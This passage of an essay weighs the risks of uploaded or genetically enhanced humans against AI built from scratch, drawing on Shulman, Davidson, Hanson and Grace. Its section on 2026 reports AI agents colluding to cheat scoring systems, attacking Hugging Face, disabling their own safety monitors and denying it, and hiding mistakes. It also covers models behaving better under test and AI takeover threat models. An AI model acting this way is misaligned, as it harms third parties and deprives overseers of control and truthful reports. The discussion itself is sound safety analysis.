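Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out what someone could do with copying, testing and deletion together. His "superorganisms" are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Engineers could build one as follows:

1. Train thousands of copies of one person in different ways, keep the copy that does best, and use it as the starting point for the next round.
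2. Put copies through long psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly, until one version's loyalties are clear.
3. Save that version and make as many copies as the work requires.
4. Delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one, before experience can change its values.

Frequently replacing an upload with a saved version would prevent the gradual drift that eroded Gandhi's reluctance to kill in the thought experiment. It might also prevent hubris syndrome, since an official restored every morning to their state on the first day in office would never accumulate years of experience in power. But it would also stop moral learning, so any errors in the saved version would persist for as long as somebody kept restoring it.

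Some uploaded people might accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an exact copy is built elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might think that being deleted and replaced with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die for her country might do so repeatedly if another copy could take up her life.

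Competition could spread this willingness to die for a group's aims, whatever those aims were. If emulations were cheap to copy, their wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the computers running them. A group that always used its members at their most alert and then deleted them could outcompete emulations who insisted on surviving.

Copies of one uploaded person could staff an entire army, police force and civil service. Suppose that each of a thousand ordinary soldiers has an independent 1% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. The chance that nobody refuses is about one in 23,000. If the soldiers are copies who all respond alike, it is 99%. Real copies would face slightly different situations, so they would not always agree, but a ruler who relied on them would still face much less restraint than one who depends on many different people.

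Shulman also imagines two countries with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Self-interested citizens would dread that outcome, but a superorganism could treat it much like routine deletion. If its economy doubled every three weeks, a rate Shulman considers possible, it could replace its losses in about ten weeks.

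Shulman doesn't regard superorganisms as purely a threat. A superorganism with one copy for every resident could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. Joint teams of copies from rival countries could inspect each other's territory, and restoring them to a saved state afterwards would stop them from bringing home secrets. A world government that relied on superorganisms might also prevent the competition that would otherwise push emulations into ever riskier changes to their own minds. Shulman therefore suggests selecting and cultivating benevolent people for the first emulations.

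That advice is sensible, but sponsors may not want benevolence. Someone looking for the most loyal version of a decent person might keep the one with the fewest scruples about following orders. The economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* presents Shulman's paper as support for the view, which Hanson had debated with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which copies of a few hundred people do most of the work, but many groups of them compete. Whether one group wins would depend heavily on the size of the first group's lead.

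### Theft and conflict

Uploads would run on computers that other people could break into. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that power is easy to steal, presumably because a thief could use it to run more workers or soldiers.

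They advised developing emulation sooner, when slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start and no single person's copies would be as likely to dominate. Publishing the technology openly would help if the computers were secure and might do harm if they were not, and on balance they tentatively favoured openness. Some of the protection from slow computers has gone, since AI companies have bought enormous amounts of computing power since 2014.

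A thief might also steal a copy of the uploaded mind. Dai feared manipulators who search for arguments that corrupt a person's values, and a stolen copy would make that search much easier. The thief could try an argument on the copy, restore it if the argument failed, and repeat this thousands of times with different arguments. The thief could then use a successful argument on the original. Carefully choosing a trustworthy person to upload would not protect against this, because every copy would have the same weakness.

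### Uploads and enhanced people compared

| Worry | Biological enhanced human | Upload | Effect of uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power changes the person or reveals bad motives | Possible | Possible | About the same |
| Others cannot hold the person to account | Worse as ability rises | Worse as ability, speed and numbers rise | Larger |
| The person stops needing others | Needs food, tools and colleagues | Needs electricity and chips, but copies can replace colleagues | Larger |
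| Events move too fast for others to respond | Thinks at roughly human speed | Could eventually run many times faster | Larger |
| One bad character has many hands | Needs recruits, or children who take 20 years to grow up | Can copy itself if it has the computers | Larger |
| Someone alters the person's motives | Slow, crude and hard to reverse | Quick and possibly hidden | Larger |
| Nobody has tested the person in extreme situations | Few tests, which the person remembers | Many tests from the same starting point | Smaller |
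| Nobody can undo a mistake | No earlier version to restore | Engineers can restore a saved version | Smaller, unless a copy has escaped |

The smaller worries in the table are smaller only while somebody else controls the computer. An upload that controlled its own hardware could refuse tests, delete the saved versions and keep its speed and copies. So an upload may be safer than an enhanced human while it is supervised and more dangerous once it is free. Keeping it under supervision would mean denying a person freedoms that any adult would expect, and the better the person was, the harder that would be to justify.

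### Whether trust in the person carries over

Trust in the original is a good reason to trust an accurate, unmodified upload that runs at about human speed and lives among people who can check it. Friends could question it about shared memories and would probably notice gross changes. Animal experiments could help before anyone is uploaded. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation keeps what the animal learned, though a retained habit is weak evidence about something as complicated as loyalty.

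For anything beyond that, several things have to be true. Suppose sponsors are 95% sure the person would use great power well, 90% sure that copying preserved the person's motives, and 90% sure that later modifications left them intact. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 77% that all three are true. Testing could raise the last two figures considerably. The first is the hardest to raise because it concerns a situation nobody has faced, and even a perfect copy would not reduce that uncertainty.

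Carlsmith counts an upload as enhanced human labour on the condition that its motives survive the process. That condition has to hold after every later change to the upload, as well as after the scan. If engineers have run a thousand versions of someone and kept the most obedient, the original person's record is little evidence of how the chosen version will behave. A saved copy of the original would be a better judge of that version than the sponsors, provided that they were willing to run the copy, tell it the truth and act on what it said.

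## Human-derived superintelligence compared with AI built from scratch

Most supporters of enhancement admit that it is dangerous but recommend it because they think AI built from scratch is more dangerous. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questioned that ranking in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note published in January 2025 and revised in May. He regarded both kinds of takeover as serious risks but ended up "leaning towards" the view that an AI takeover would be less bad. He called the note rough and had limited confidence in its methods.

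### What evolution and training reward

Davidson says that people fall well short of their own moral standards, whereas he found the AI systems of the time patient, honest, humble and kind. He thinks this difference comes from how each was formed. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, so evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Culture discourages selfishness, but parents and neighbours can't read thoughts or watch anyone all the time, so people keep benefiting from subtler kinds throughout their lives.

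AI developers have more control over a model's training than parents have over a child's upbringing. A language model first learns from text that includes plenty of selfishness and malice, but its developers then reward only answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. They can monitor the model constantly and reward it for kindness far more often than anyone rewards a child.

That account is weakest in its use of the word "seem". Davidson accepts that as AI systems outgrow their overseers, developers may increasingly reward them for passing off poor work as good. He also expected future systems to learn largely from automated tasks, such as programming, in which a computer scores the result, because developers were running out of text. That kind of training favours drives that get work done, such as a strong desire to solve hard problems or an aversion to a clock showing that the task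 is running late. An AI with such drives might turn most of the future into something of no value to people, though Davidson thinks some of the kindness it learned in training would survive. He suggests training programming systems in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes scoring them on how they treated everyone.

### Comparing only those who would seize power

Davidson compares the humans who would seize power with the AI systems that would, rather than the average human with the average AI, because most humans and AI systems might never take over anything. At first this makes AI look worse, because its values are harder to predict. We know roughly how people vary, and most of them like friendship, games and love. Nobody knows what future AI systems will value, so their values could be better than ours on average and still include much worse possibilities.

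Suppose, for illustration, that every mind has a goodness score. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with a higher mean, 1, but a spread of 2. Any mind that scores below −1 seizes power when it gets the chance. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean in both groups, so a human and an AI each have a 16% chance of falling below it. The lowest 16% of a bell curve lie on average 1.53 standard deviations below the mean. The humans who take over therefore have an average score of −1.5, while the AI systems that take over average 1 − 2 × 1.53, or about −2.1.

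Davidson then rejects part of this picture, because goodness may not decide who seizes power. Someone with admirable plans might seize power to carry them out, while someone with selfish plans might leave others alone out of respect for the law. He thinks takeover depends more on a separate disposition to cooperate and to respect other people's property and freedom, whatever one's own aims. We could call this trait restraint. If an AI takes over, its developers have clearly failed to give it restraint, but they may have done better at giving it good aims.

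Let r be the correlation between restraint and goodness, and suppose that the 16% with the least restraint seize power. The average goodness of those who take over is then

mean − 1.53 × r × spread

Suppose r is 0.8 for humans, because ruthless people tend to be unkind in other ways too, and 0.3 for AI, because restraint may be hard to train for reasons that don't affect kindness.

| | Humans | AI |
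|---|---|---|
| Average goodness of all | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of seizing power | 16% | 16% |
| Average goodness of those who take over, if goodness decides | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Average goodness of those who take over, if restraint decides | −1.2 | 0.1 |

With these means and spreads, the order reverses and the AI that takes over is the better ruler, as long as r for AI is below about 0.73. If r is 0.8 for both, AI is worse again, at −1.4.

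Nobody has measured r, but there is some evidence that it isn't small. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. Bad traits in a model may therefore occur together more often than Davidson hoped.

The two 16% figures also mean different things. Among 100 powerful people, about 16 would seize power if they could, and the other 84 might stop them. The spread for AI comes mostly from our not knowing how a training method will turn out, so the AI figure is closer to a 16% chance that every copy of a widely used system would seize power together.

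### A human using AI and a human who is the superintelligence

The human in Davidson's note has an ordinary mind and uses obedient AI to take over the world. Much of the argument also applies to an enhanced human or an upload who seizes power through their own ability. Evolution shaped their motives too, and those willing to take over would again be worse than average. Davidson expects such people to be high in dark triad traits, which fits the fear that power attracts ruthless people. With uploads, though, sponsors have at least some control over who is chosen.

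The benefit of choosing whom to amplify depends on security. A reader commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* notes that if an AI company guards its models poorly, the person who ends up in control will be someone willing and able to rob the company, or even a government. If it guards them well, the range of people who might gain control is much better. Similarly, sponsors of an upload could choose someone of excellent character, but a thief could steal a copy and alter it.

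Other differences make a human-derived superintelligence more dangerous than Davidson's human. Another reader is somewhat reassured that a human tyrant sleeps, ages, has one body that others can attack, and may have kinder heirs. Someone replied that strong AI could protect a ruler from assassins and perhaps from ageing. An upload would not need that help. A third reader thinks that humans are more frightening than AI at any given level of power, but that AI is the greater danger overall because biology limits how powerful a human can become. By that reasoning, an upload would be more frightening than an equally powerful AI, and the biological limit that makes AI the greater danger would not apply.

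Davidson also lists incompetence as a drawback of a human takeover, since the ruler might mishandle threats or dangerous technology on a huge scale. He notes that a ruler who followed AI advice would avoid this. A human-derived superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes even without advice, which is an advantage if its aims are good.

The aims of a human-derived superintelligence are less certain than those of Davidson's human, whose brain nobody has altered. Enhancement or copying might leave people's average goodness unchanged but make it vary more from person to person. In the example, if the human spread rose from 1 to 2 and r stayed at 0.8, the average goodness of those who took over would fall from −1.2 to −2.4, which is worse than any figure in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares want only modest enhancement, partly to keep people within the known human range.

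Davidson gives one reason to hope that a human ruler would improve. Many unkind people hurt others to get something, and someone who already has the world and unlimited wealth has less to gain by doing so. A human-derived superintelligence could become secure sooner than any dictator, so the argument should apply to it at least as well. The argument does not apply to people who enjoy hurting others.

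### Whether AI would want anything we recognise

Davidson expects that even an AI that sought power would pursue something humans could recognise and largely approve of, because he thinks the world divides naturally into general concepts that people and AI both learn.

Critics answer that trained systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, an image classifier meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers, because doctors often place a ruler beside a suspicious growth before photographing it. The critic who raised such cases admits that researchers can usually describe the mistaken goal in ordinary words once they find it. He suspects this will get harder as systems grow more complex, but calls that an intuition. Some evidence supports it. When researchers describe in words what one part of a network does and replace that part with something that follows the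 description, the replacement often fails to do the job, so the description must have been incomplete.

A more radical reply is that good conduct in training is almost no evidence about a system's goals. If a clever system would behave well in training whatever it wanted, rewarding kindness could never separate kind systems from cunning ones. On this view, developers end up with an AI whose goals are more or less random, and a takeover would be little further evidence about those goals.

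In the example, this is an objection to giving AI a mean of 1. The AI that takes over still does better than the human as long as its mean is above about −0.3, so moderate pessimism about training would not change the ranking. Someone who thinks random goals are nearly worthless to humanity would put the mean far lower. The conditioning step matters less than how hard alignment turns out to be. One reader makes the same point, saying Davidson would be right if developers had stuck to training on text plus a little training on human ratings, but is probably wrong about systems that learn mainly from being rewarded for results. Another replies that developers can still shape such a system's values by controlling the data, though he agrees that automated rewards make this harder.

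The choice Davidson describes also differs from the one that supporters of enhancement face. He compares a world where a human takes over with one where an AI does. A reader points out that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world that only just solved it with one that only just failed, and an AI that was only slightly misaligned would probably keep some human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world is nowhere near solving alignment, so they compare enhanced humans with an AI far worse than a slightly misaligned one.

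### Extinction and cruelty

Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, but an AI with an unintended goal might kill everyone as a side effect. Critics of Davidson's note see this as the main reason to prefer a human tyrant to such an AI, since the tyrant would want other people around, at least unless AI companions replaced them.

One reader adds that the worst of a human tyranny would be near the tyrant. Power-hungry people often have terrible plans for those around them, but few care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well. His opponent replies that most people have opinions about how everyone ought to live, some of them ugly, and that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send machines to turn distant matter into stored energy instead of leaving it for settlers. This is an odd goal for a person, but less odd for an upload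 who could expect to be alive billions of years later.

However, Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI to do things worse than killing everyone. People torture out of sadism and revenge. An AI with alien goals would have no reason to keep people alive to hurt them, and developers try not to reward such motives. A supporter of this view lists many reasons people make others suffer, including envy, religious dogma, ideas of justice and the wish to preserve a hierarchy.

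How to weigh the two dangers depends on how much worse than extinction a cruel regime would be. For example, if extinction is worth 0 and a good future 100, an AI takeover with a 60% chance of causing extinction and a 40% chance of leading to a mediocre future worth 50 would have an average value of 20. A human takeover with a 95% chance of a poor future worth 40 and a 5% chance of a cruel one would be worse only if the cruel future were worth less than −360, which is more than 3.6 times as far below extinction as a good future is above it. Some people in the discussion would accept a figure like that because they think death is clearly better than endless torture. Others think almost nothing short of deliberate torture on a vast scale is as bad as extinction, because extinction can never be undone.

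Sponsors of enhancement can do something about the 5% by screening candidates, since cruelty tends to leave traces in an adult's life. Clearer Thinking found no sign in its sample that more intelligent people are more sadistic. A developer can't screen an AI for goals that nobody has thought of. In people, a desire for revenge is harder to screen for than cruelty, because it depends on what happens to them later. An upload whom engineers had deceived a thousand times to test her loyalty would have a reason to want revenge.

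### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Davidson judged AI mainly by the chatbots of early 2025, but developers' tests of later systems mostly support his claim about averages. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, though some kinds of misbehaviour had increased. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than the previous Sonnet on most measures, but less well aligned than the company's more capable models. Greater ability and better conduct therefore seem to go together in these models, as Harris hoped they would in people.

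Better average conduct doesn't necessarily make a system less dangerous. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model was both the best-aligned it had released and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. If it misbehaves a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times greater. The same arithmetic applies to an enhanced human who is kinder than average.

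These test results may also make the models look better than they are, because models, like people, may behave better when they know they are being observed. Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that misbehaviour rose modestly when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that developers' verdicts on a later model were more confident than their methods justified. The judges were mostly models from the same family as the one being judged, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

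Readers of Davidson's note had already argued about what such tests can show. One compared the chatbot Claude to an alien who has learned our language and realised that we will kill it unless it is nice. Another asked for evidence that Claude would behave differently if fooled into thinking it controlled the world, and questioned what it could mean to play a role in every situation without really being that character. The best answer was that controlling the world is so unlike anything in training that a good record might not carry over, which is the same doubt Dai raised about people.

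In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to measure how well they could exploit flaws in software. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it.

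The agents realised that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% joined. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents, but few of the others had come across the board and the invitation. The overall rate was therefore low more because most agents lacked the opportunity than because they held back. The revelation explanation accounts for the behaviour of people without power in the same way.

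The agents' motives match Davidson's forecast surprisingly well. Wijk and colleagues describe a strong drive to get a passing score, much like the drives he expected automated tasks to produce, but no cruelty or wish to rule anyone. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard on deceiving the scoring system and some found ways to falsify parts of their own records. The second half of the worked example assumed roughly this combination of low restraint and no malice in AI. But the example also gives AI a positive goodness score, and a mind that cares mainly about passing a test might make a future with nothing good in it.

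Davidson did not foresee that AI agents would be loyal to their group. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and pressed one another to make such sacrifices "in a very human way". Shulman had expected that kind of self-sacrifice from copies of an upload selected for it. Nobody had deliberately selected these agents for self-sacrifice, although OpenAI had trained some of them to cooperate in certain settings. Cotra thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to an AI takeover. A reader of her essay suggested a simpler description, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

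The investigators could not question the main model involved, a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, so the investigators' account may be too charitable. They also could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

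In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. OpenAI paused its staff's use of a model built for long tasks because of incidents it had observed. In October it disclosed that two agents had switched off or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one had then denied it. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reported that the company did not yet know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to avoid being watched. Better instructions might solve the first problem, but the second would mean the models had begun to look for gaps in their oversight.

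Nobody can calculate a rate of misconduct from these cases, because the public record depends heavily on what companies choose to report. OpenAI admitted in September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The admission came after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company then published its first six reports under a new disclosure policy. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, summarises them as models hiding mistakes and making up data, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, mentions one that removed an "obligation to be subservient". A company that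 reports more incidents may just be more honest than its rivals. Historians have been able to study human rulers' misconduct without the rulers' permission, even if only after their deaths.

The year's record should lower confidence that trained AI has restraint, but it gives little support to the fear that AI is vindictive. It is least informative about the most important case, in which an AI holds power that people cannot take back, because none of these systems had such power. No record exists for greatly enhanced humans.

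### What language models take from people

The division between human-derived minds and AI built from scratch is less sharp than it sounds. A language model is partly human-derived because it learns from what billions of people have written, including their moral arguments, jokes, threats and excuses, though it isn't copied from one person's working brain as an upload is.

Training on human writing gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A mind that learned from this writing is more likely to have goals that people can recognise, which narrows the range of possible goals that makes AI look dangerous in the first half of the worked example. But the writing also describes sadism and revenge in great detail. A critic of Davidson's note observes that all the badness of humans is in the training data, and that users have often got a polite chatbot to play a vicious character. If so, the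 claim that only a human takeover could be cruel is too strong, because a superintelligence that had learned to imitate cruel people might act as they do, whether or not it enjoyed it.

An uploaded person has one character, which friends have known for decades, whereas a language model can produce thousands, and its developers try to train it to keep to one. The upload's advantage shrinks if engineers repeatedly copy it and keep whichever version performs best. Developers already do this with language models, and each round of training on automated tasks reduces the influence of the original human text on the model's behavior. An upload trained the same way would start closer to us, but the rewards would push it in much the same direction.

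## Whether institutions could keep enhanced people in check

People who run institutions rarely know anyone's true character. A bank manager counts the money in the till every evening without knowing whether the cashier is honest. James Madison, who defended the proposed American constitution in 1788, wanted the ambition of each branch of government to counteract the ambition of the others. Societies have long lived with people who are both very able and very selfish, largely by relying on courts, auditors, newspapers and rival parties. Perhaps enhanced people need not be good either, as long as these checks still work on them.

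### Shared law or shared values

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) makes the best-known version of this argument about robots. It asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property, and few would choose by how the inhabitants answer survey questions about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge newcomers to their own country in the same way, because what the newcomers want doesn't matter much if they can get it from others only by trading.

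Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be as capable as possible, because they will make better partners. Later, when people have few skills to offer, they will be like retirees, living on what they own and needing only neighbours who respect property. That could be comfortable, because if the economy grew a thousandfold and ordinary people kept 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as all of humanity has today.

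Hanson's students wanted weak robots that would be easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a reason to think such treatment would be dangerous. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best by permanently disempowering the other, though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, as corporations do. Enhanced humans would have these rights from birth, and a government that revoked them out of fear could provoke such a conflict.

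Law also has the advantage that people know how to make it. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which designers could prove that AI systems, and any successors those systems built, would always keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. Katja Grace, a researcher who has written several replies to Hanson, points out in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that you get far less by trading with the world economy than you would if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. That is a reason to hope for good values, but people who can't verify them still need something else to rely on.

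### What the law depends on

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace works out when law would protect the weak. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Under such a promise, two things deter even unkind people from robbing a minority. The robber must secretly recruit people who together hold most of the power, and anyone they approach may report them. Potential recruits also have to consider that a successful robbery would set a precedent, and that they might belong to the next minority.

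Both depend on nobody being stronger than everyone else combined. Suppose there are n enhanced people, each a times as powerful as an ordinary person, and N ordinary people. Acting together, the enhanced outweigh everyone else if

n × a > N

To match the combined power of everyone else in a world of 8 billion, 10,000 enhanced people would each need about 800,000 times the power of an ordinary person. If there were 200 million of them, which is twenty years of births at the rate Millidge imagined, each would need about 40 times the power. Power here means the ability to win a conflict, which depends on money, weapons and positions of authority as well as intelligence.

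Grace thinks that having many powerless people isn't necessarily a problem if there are enough powerful ones to make a conspiracy among them difficult. She worries more about an obvious dividing line, because if everyone expects the powerful to side with each other against the weak, they can do so without plotting. She therefore warns against separate laws for separate groups. The Cherokee had a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land. American soldiers drove them out anyway in 1838, because too few of the people with the power to enforce the law were on their side.

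A commenter on Hanson's essay objects that any such law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. He thinks AI systems might restrain one another if they were plentiful and competed, but that nothing would restrain a single dominant one. The objection applies equally to a single human-derived superintelligence. Hanson's argument is strong where no one person or united group can dominate, but it doesn't explain how to keep the world that way.

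The comparison with retirement also has a weakness. Workers could outvote pensioners and take their savings, but they have reasons not to, since they have elderly parents and expect to grow old. Genetically enhanced people would have ordinary parents, at least in the first generation, but would never become ordinary. They might also change the law rather than break it, as governments do when they raise the pension age.

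### Slower, wider and more open enhancement

*HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that fast increases in ability may happen too quickly for society to adjust its controls. Slower increases would give it more time. But at 15 IQ points a generation, genetic changes would take about 175 years to reach the target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, seven standard deviations above the average. Sponsors who took bigger steps would still have to wait until the children were middle-aged to see how they behaved in high office, and a rival country might go ahead without waiting.

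Enhancing many people instead of a few would let them check one another, which protects against a lone tyrant. But it also raises n in the formula above, making it easier for the enhanced as a group to outweigh everyone else. For robots, Grace suggested making a great variety, including mixtures of robot and human, to blur the line between the two. Enhancement would blur the line between enhanced and unenhanced people in the same way if it came in many degrees and was spread across ordinary families. The line would be clearest if a clinic produced a large group of one distinct type.

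Benson-Tilsen assumes that access will be open, partly for practical reasons. He thinks a programme that enhanced only good people would justifiably cause a lot of conflict, so its sponsors could seldom be very selective. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, which gives society a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early development is over. He doesn't think an inventor must share a method immediately.

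Restricted access would let sponsors turn away someone with a record of cruelty, and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for a carefully chosen team requires at least some selection. But whoever chose would have enormous power, and a country that kept enhancement to itself might frighten others into building AI faster to keep up. Enhancement developers could also avoid restrictions by moving abroad. A participant in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay names Singapore and Costa Rica as the sort of places that might not interfere with a large investment. Open access would admit cruel people too, and if the treatment were expensive, the rich would still get it first.

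### Limits on those who hold power

Jarrett reports that Owen and Davidson saw the most immediate hope of preventing hubris syndrome in political systems that hold leaders to account, and in rules such as the two-term limit on American presidents. A term limit has the advantage that ordinary people can enforce it just by counting the years, without judging anyone's character or following anyone's reasoning.

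A term limit restricts how long someone can hold an office, but they can keep their influence after leaving it. When Vladimir Putin reached the limit on consecutive terms in 2008, he became prime minister, kept most of his influence and returned as president four years later. An enhanced person might never need an office, because they could have influence through a president who couldn't manage without their advice.

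Candid advisers deal with this better, since they can follow a powerful person from job to job. In his 2010 lecture, Owen called them "toe-holders", after a remark by Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe. Andrew Bonar Law restrained Lloyd George until Bonar Law left the cabinet in March 1921, and the Conservatives abandoned Lloyd George the following year. William Whitelaw restrained Thatcher until he left her government early in 1988, and her own members of Parliament removed her in 1990. Howe died in office, and Bonar Law and Whitelaw left because of ill health. Because the leaders hadn't driven them out, these departures are better evidence that the advisers mattered than dismissals would have been, although three cases are very few.

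An adviser need not be as clever as the person they advise. Clementine Churchill objected to her husband's contempt for other people, not to his strategy, and an enhanced person's unenhanced brother or sister could notice the same contempt. But nothing obliges a powerful person to keep such an adviser. Owen says that George W. Bush had nobody to check him and that his vice-president, Dick Cheney, made his hubris worse.

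Overseers less able than the people they supervise can rely on rules that take no special insight to enforce. For example, two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, and this rule works the same way however intelligent they are. Institutions could likewise impose spending limits, waiting periods and second signatures on enhanced people, and ask rival experts to review important work. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of finding a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 83% if they work independently, but only 30% if they all share the same blind spots.

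Clever people will look for gaps in oversight, as Indonesian village officials did when they responded to audits by giving more jobs to relatives. A less obvious danger is that a good record could persuade overseers to relax the rules. An enhanced researcher who had been right in twenty disputes with the safety committee would have a strong argument for skipping the twenty-first review, and the committee's members might sincerely agree. Safeguards such as waiting periods protect people only if committees refuse to waive them, even for the researchers who most deserve their trust.

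### Whether enhancement can be undone

Reversible methods, such as drugs and removable implants, would let sponsors correct a mistake, but the enhanced person may not want to give up the enhancement. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself. When the company behind it ran out of money, she tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it. An enhanced person would probably feel at least as strongly about losing much of their intelligence, and would be better able to prevent it.

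Nobody can reverse a genetic enhancement that has shaped a brain since before birth. Sponsors could instead make the person's authority reversible, by granting it for short periods and particular tasks. This works only while the person's power comes mainly from that authority, and not from owning the factories or knowing something that nobody else can work out.

### A first cohort that acts together

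Grace's account of law relies on conspirators betraying one another, but the first enhanced people might be unusually unwilling to do that. They might have grown up together, felt misunderstood by everyone else and suffered for being different. If a plot needs 200 members and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 2%. If loyalty lowers each member's chance of reporting it to 0.1%, the chance that nobody does rises to about 82%.

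Enhanced people could cause harm without plotting to, however. Benson-Tilsen fears that members of a close cohort might share blind spots and crowd into one field, such as AI research. Companies might recruit them for that field. If they all argued for the same thing, they might persuade the public to allow something reckless.

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb are a partial precedent. They worked in isolation toward a shared goal. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined because of Germany's bomb project, and he left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given it up. He is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. After the war, when many of the scientists had returned to universities, they argued bitterly in public about the hydrogen bomb. Brilliant people evidently do check each other, but less when they live together and have an urgent goal. Sponsors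 could therefore spread the first enhanced people among different countries, employers and ordinary schools, though they would lose some of the benefit of an elite research team.

### What to do with a dangerous person

Millidge asks what we would do if 10% of a group of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He lists execution, life imprisonment and some sort of forced re-education, and thinks all of them lead towards dystopia. If ten million enhanced people were born each year, as he imagines, 10% would be a million sociopaths a year, more than half the number of people now in American prisons and jails.

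His example combines two cases that the law treats differently. Plotting to seize power is already a crime, and a court with evidence of it could imprison an enhanced conspirator like any other. The harder case is someone who has done nothing but seems likely to. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 enhanced people are dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous people and 90% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous people and 90 harmless ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, it would flag 9 dangerous people and 99 harmless ones.

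From 2005, courts in England and Wales could give people who had committed serious offences sentences of imprisonment for public protection. These kept people in prison after their minimum term until they could convince a parole board that they were safe. Parliament abolished the sentences in 2012, but not for people already serving them, and some were still in prison more than a decade later. An enhanced prisoner would find it even harder to prove that they had changed, because the board would know how well they could pretend.

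Restricting what people may do is milder than locking them up. A court can ban a dishonest director from running companies without sending him to prison, and it could ban an enhanced person from weapons research or from controlling large computers. Adult volunteers could agree to monitoring and a ban on holding office before their treatment began, but people enhanced as embryos could not. Special rules for everyone enhanced would also draw the clear line that Grace warns against, and might produce the resentment that makes people dangerous. Rules that applied to anyone doing the restricted work, enhanced or not, would be safer.

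### What modest enhancement could show

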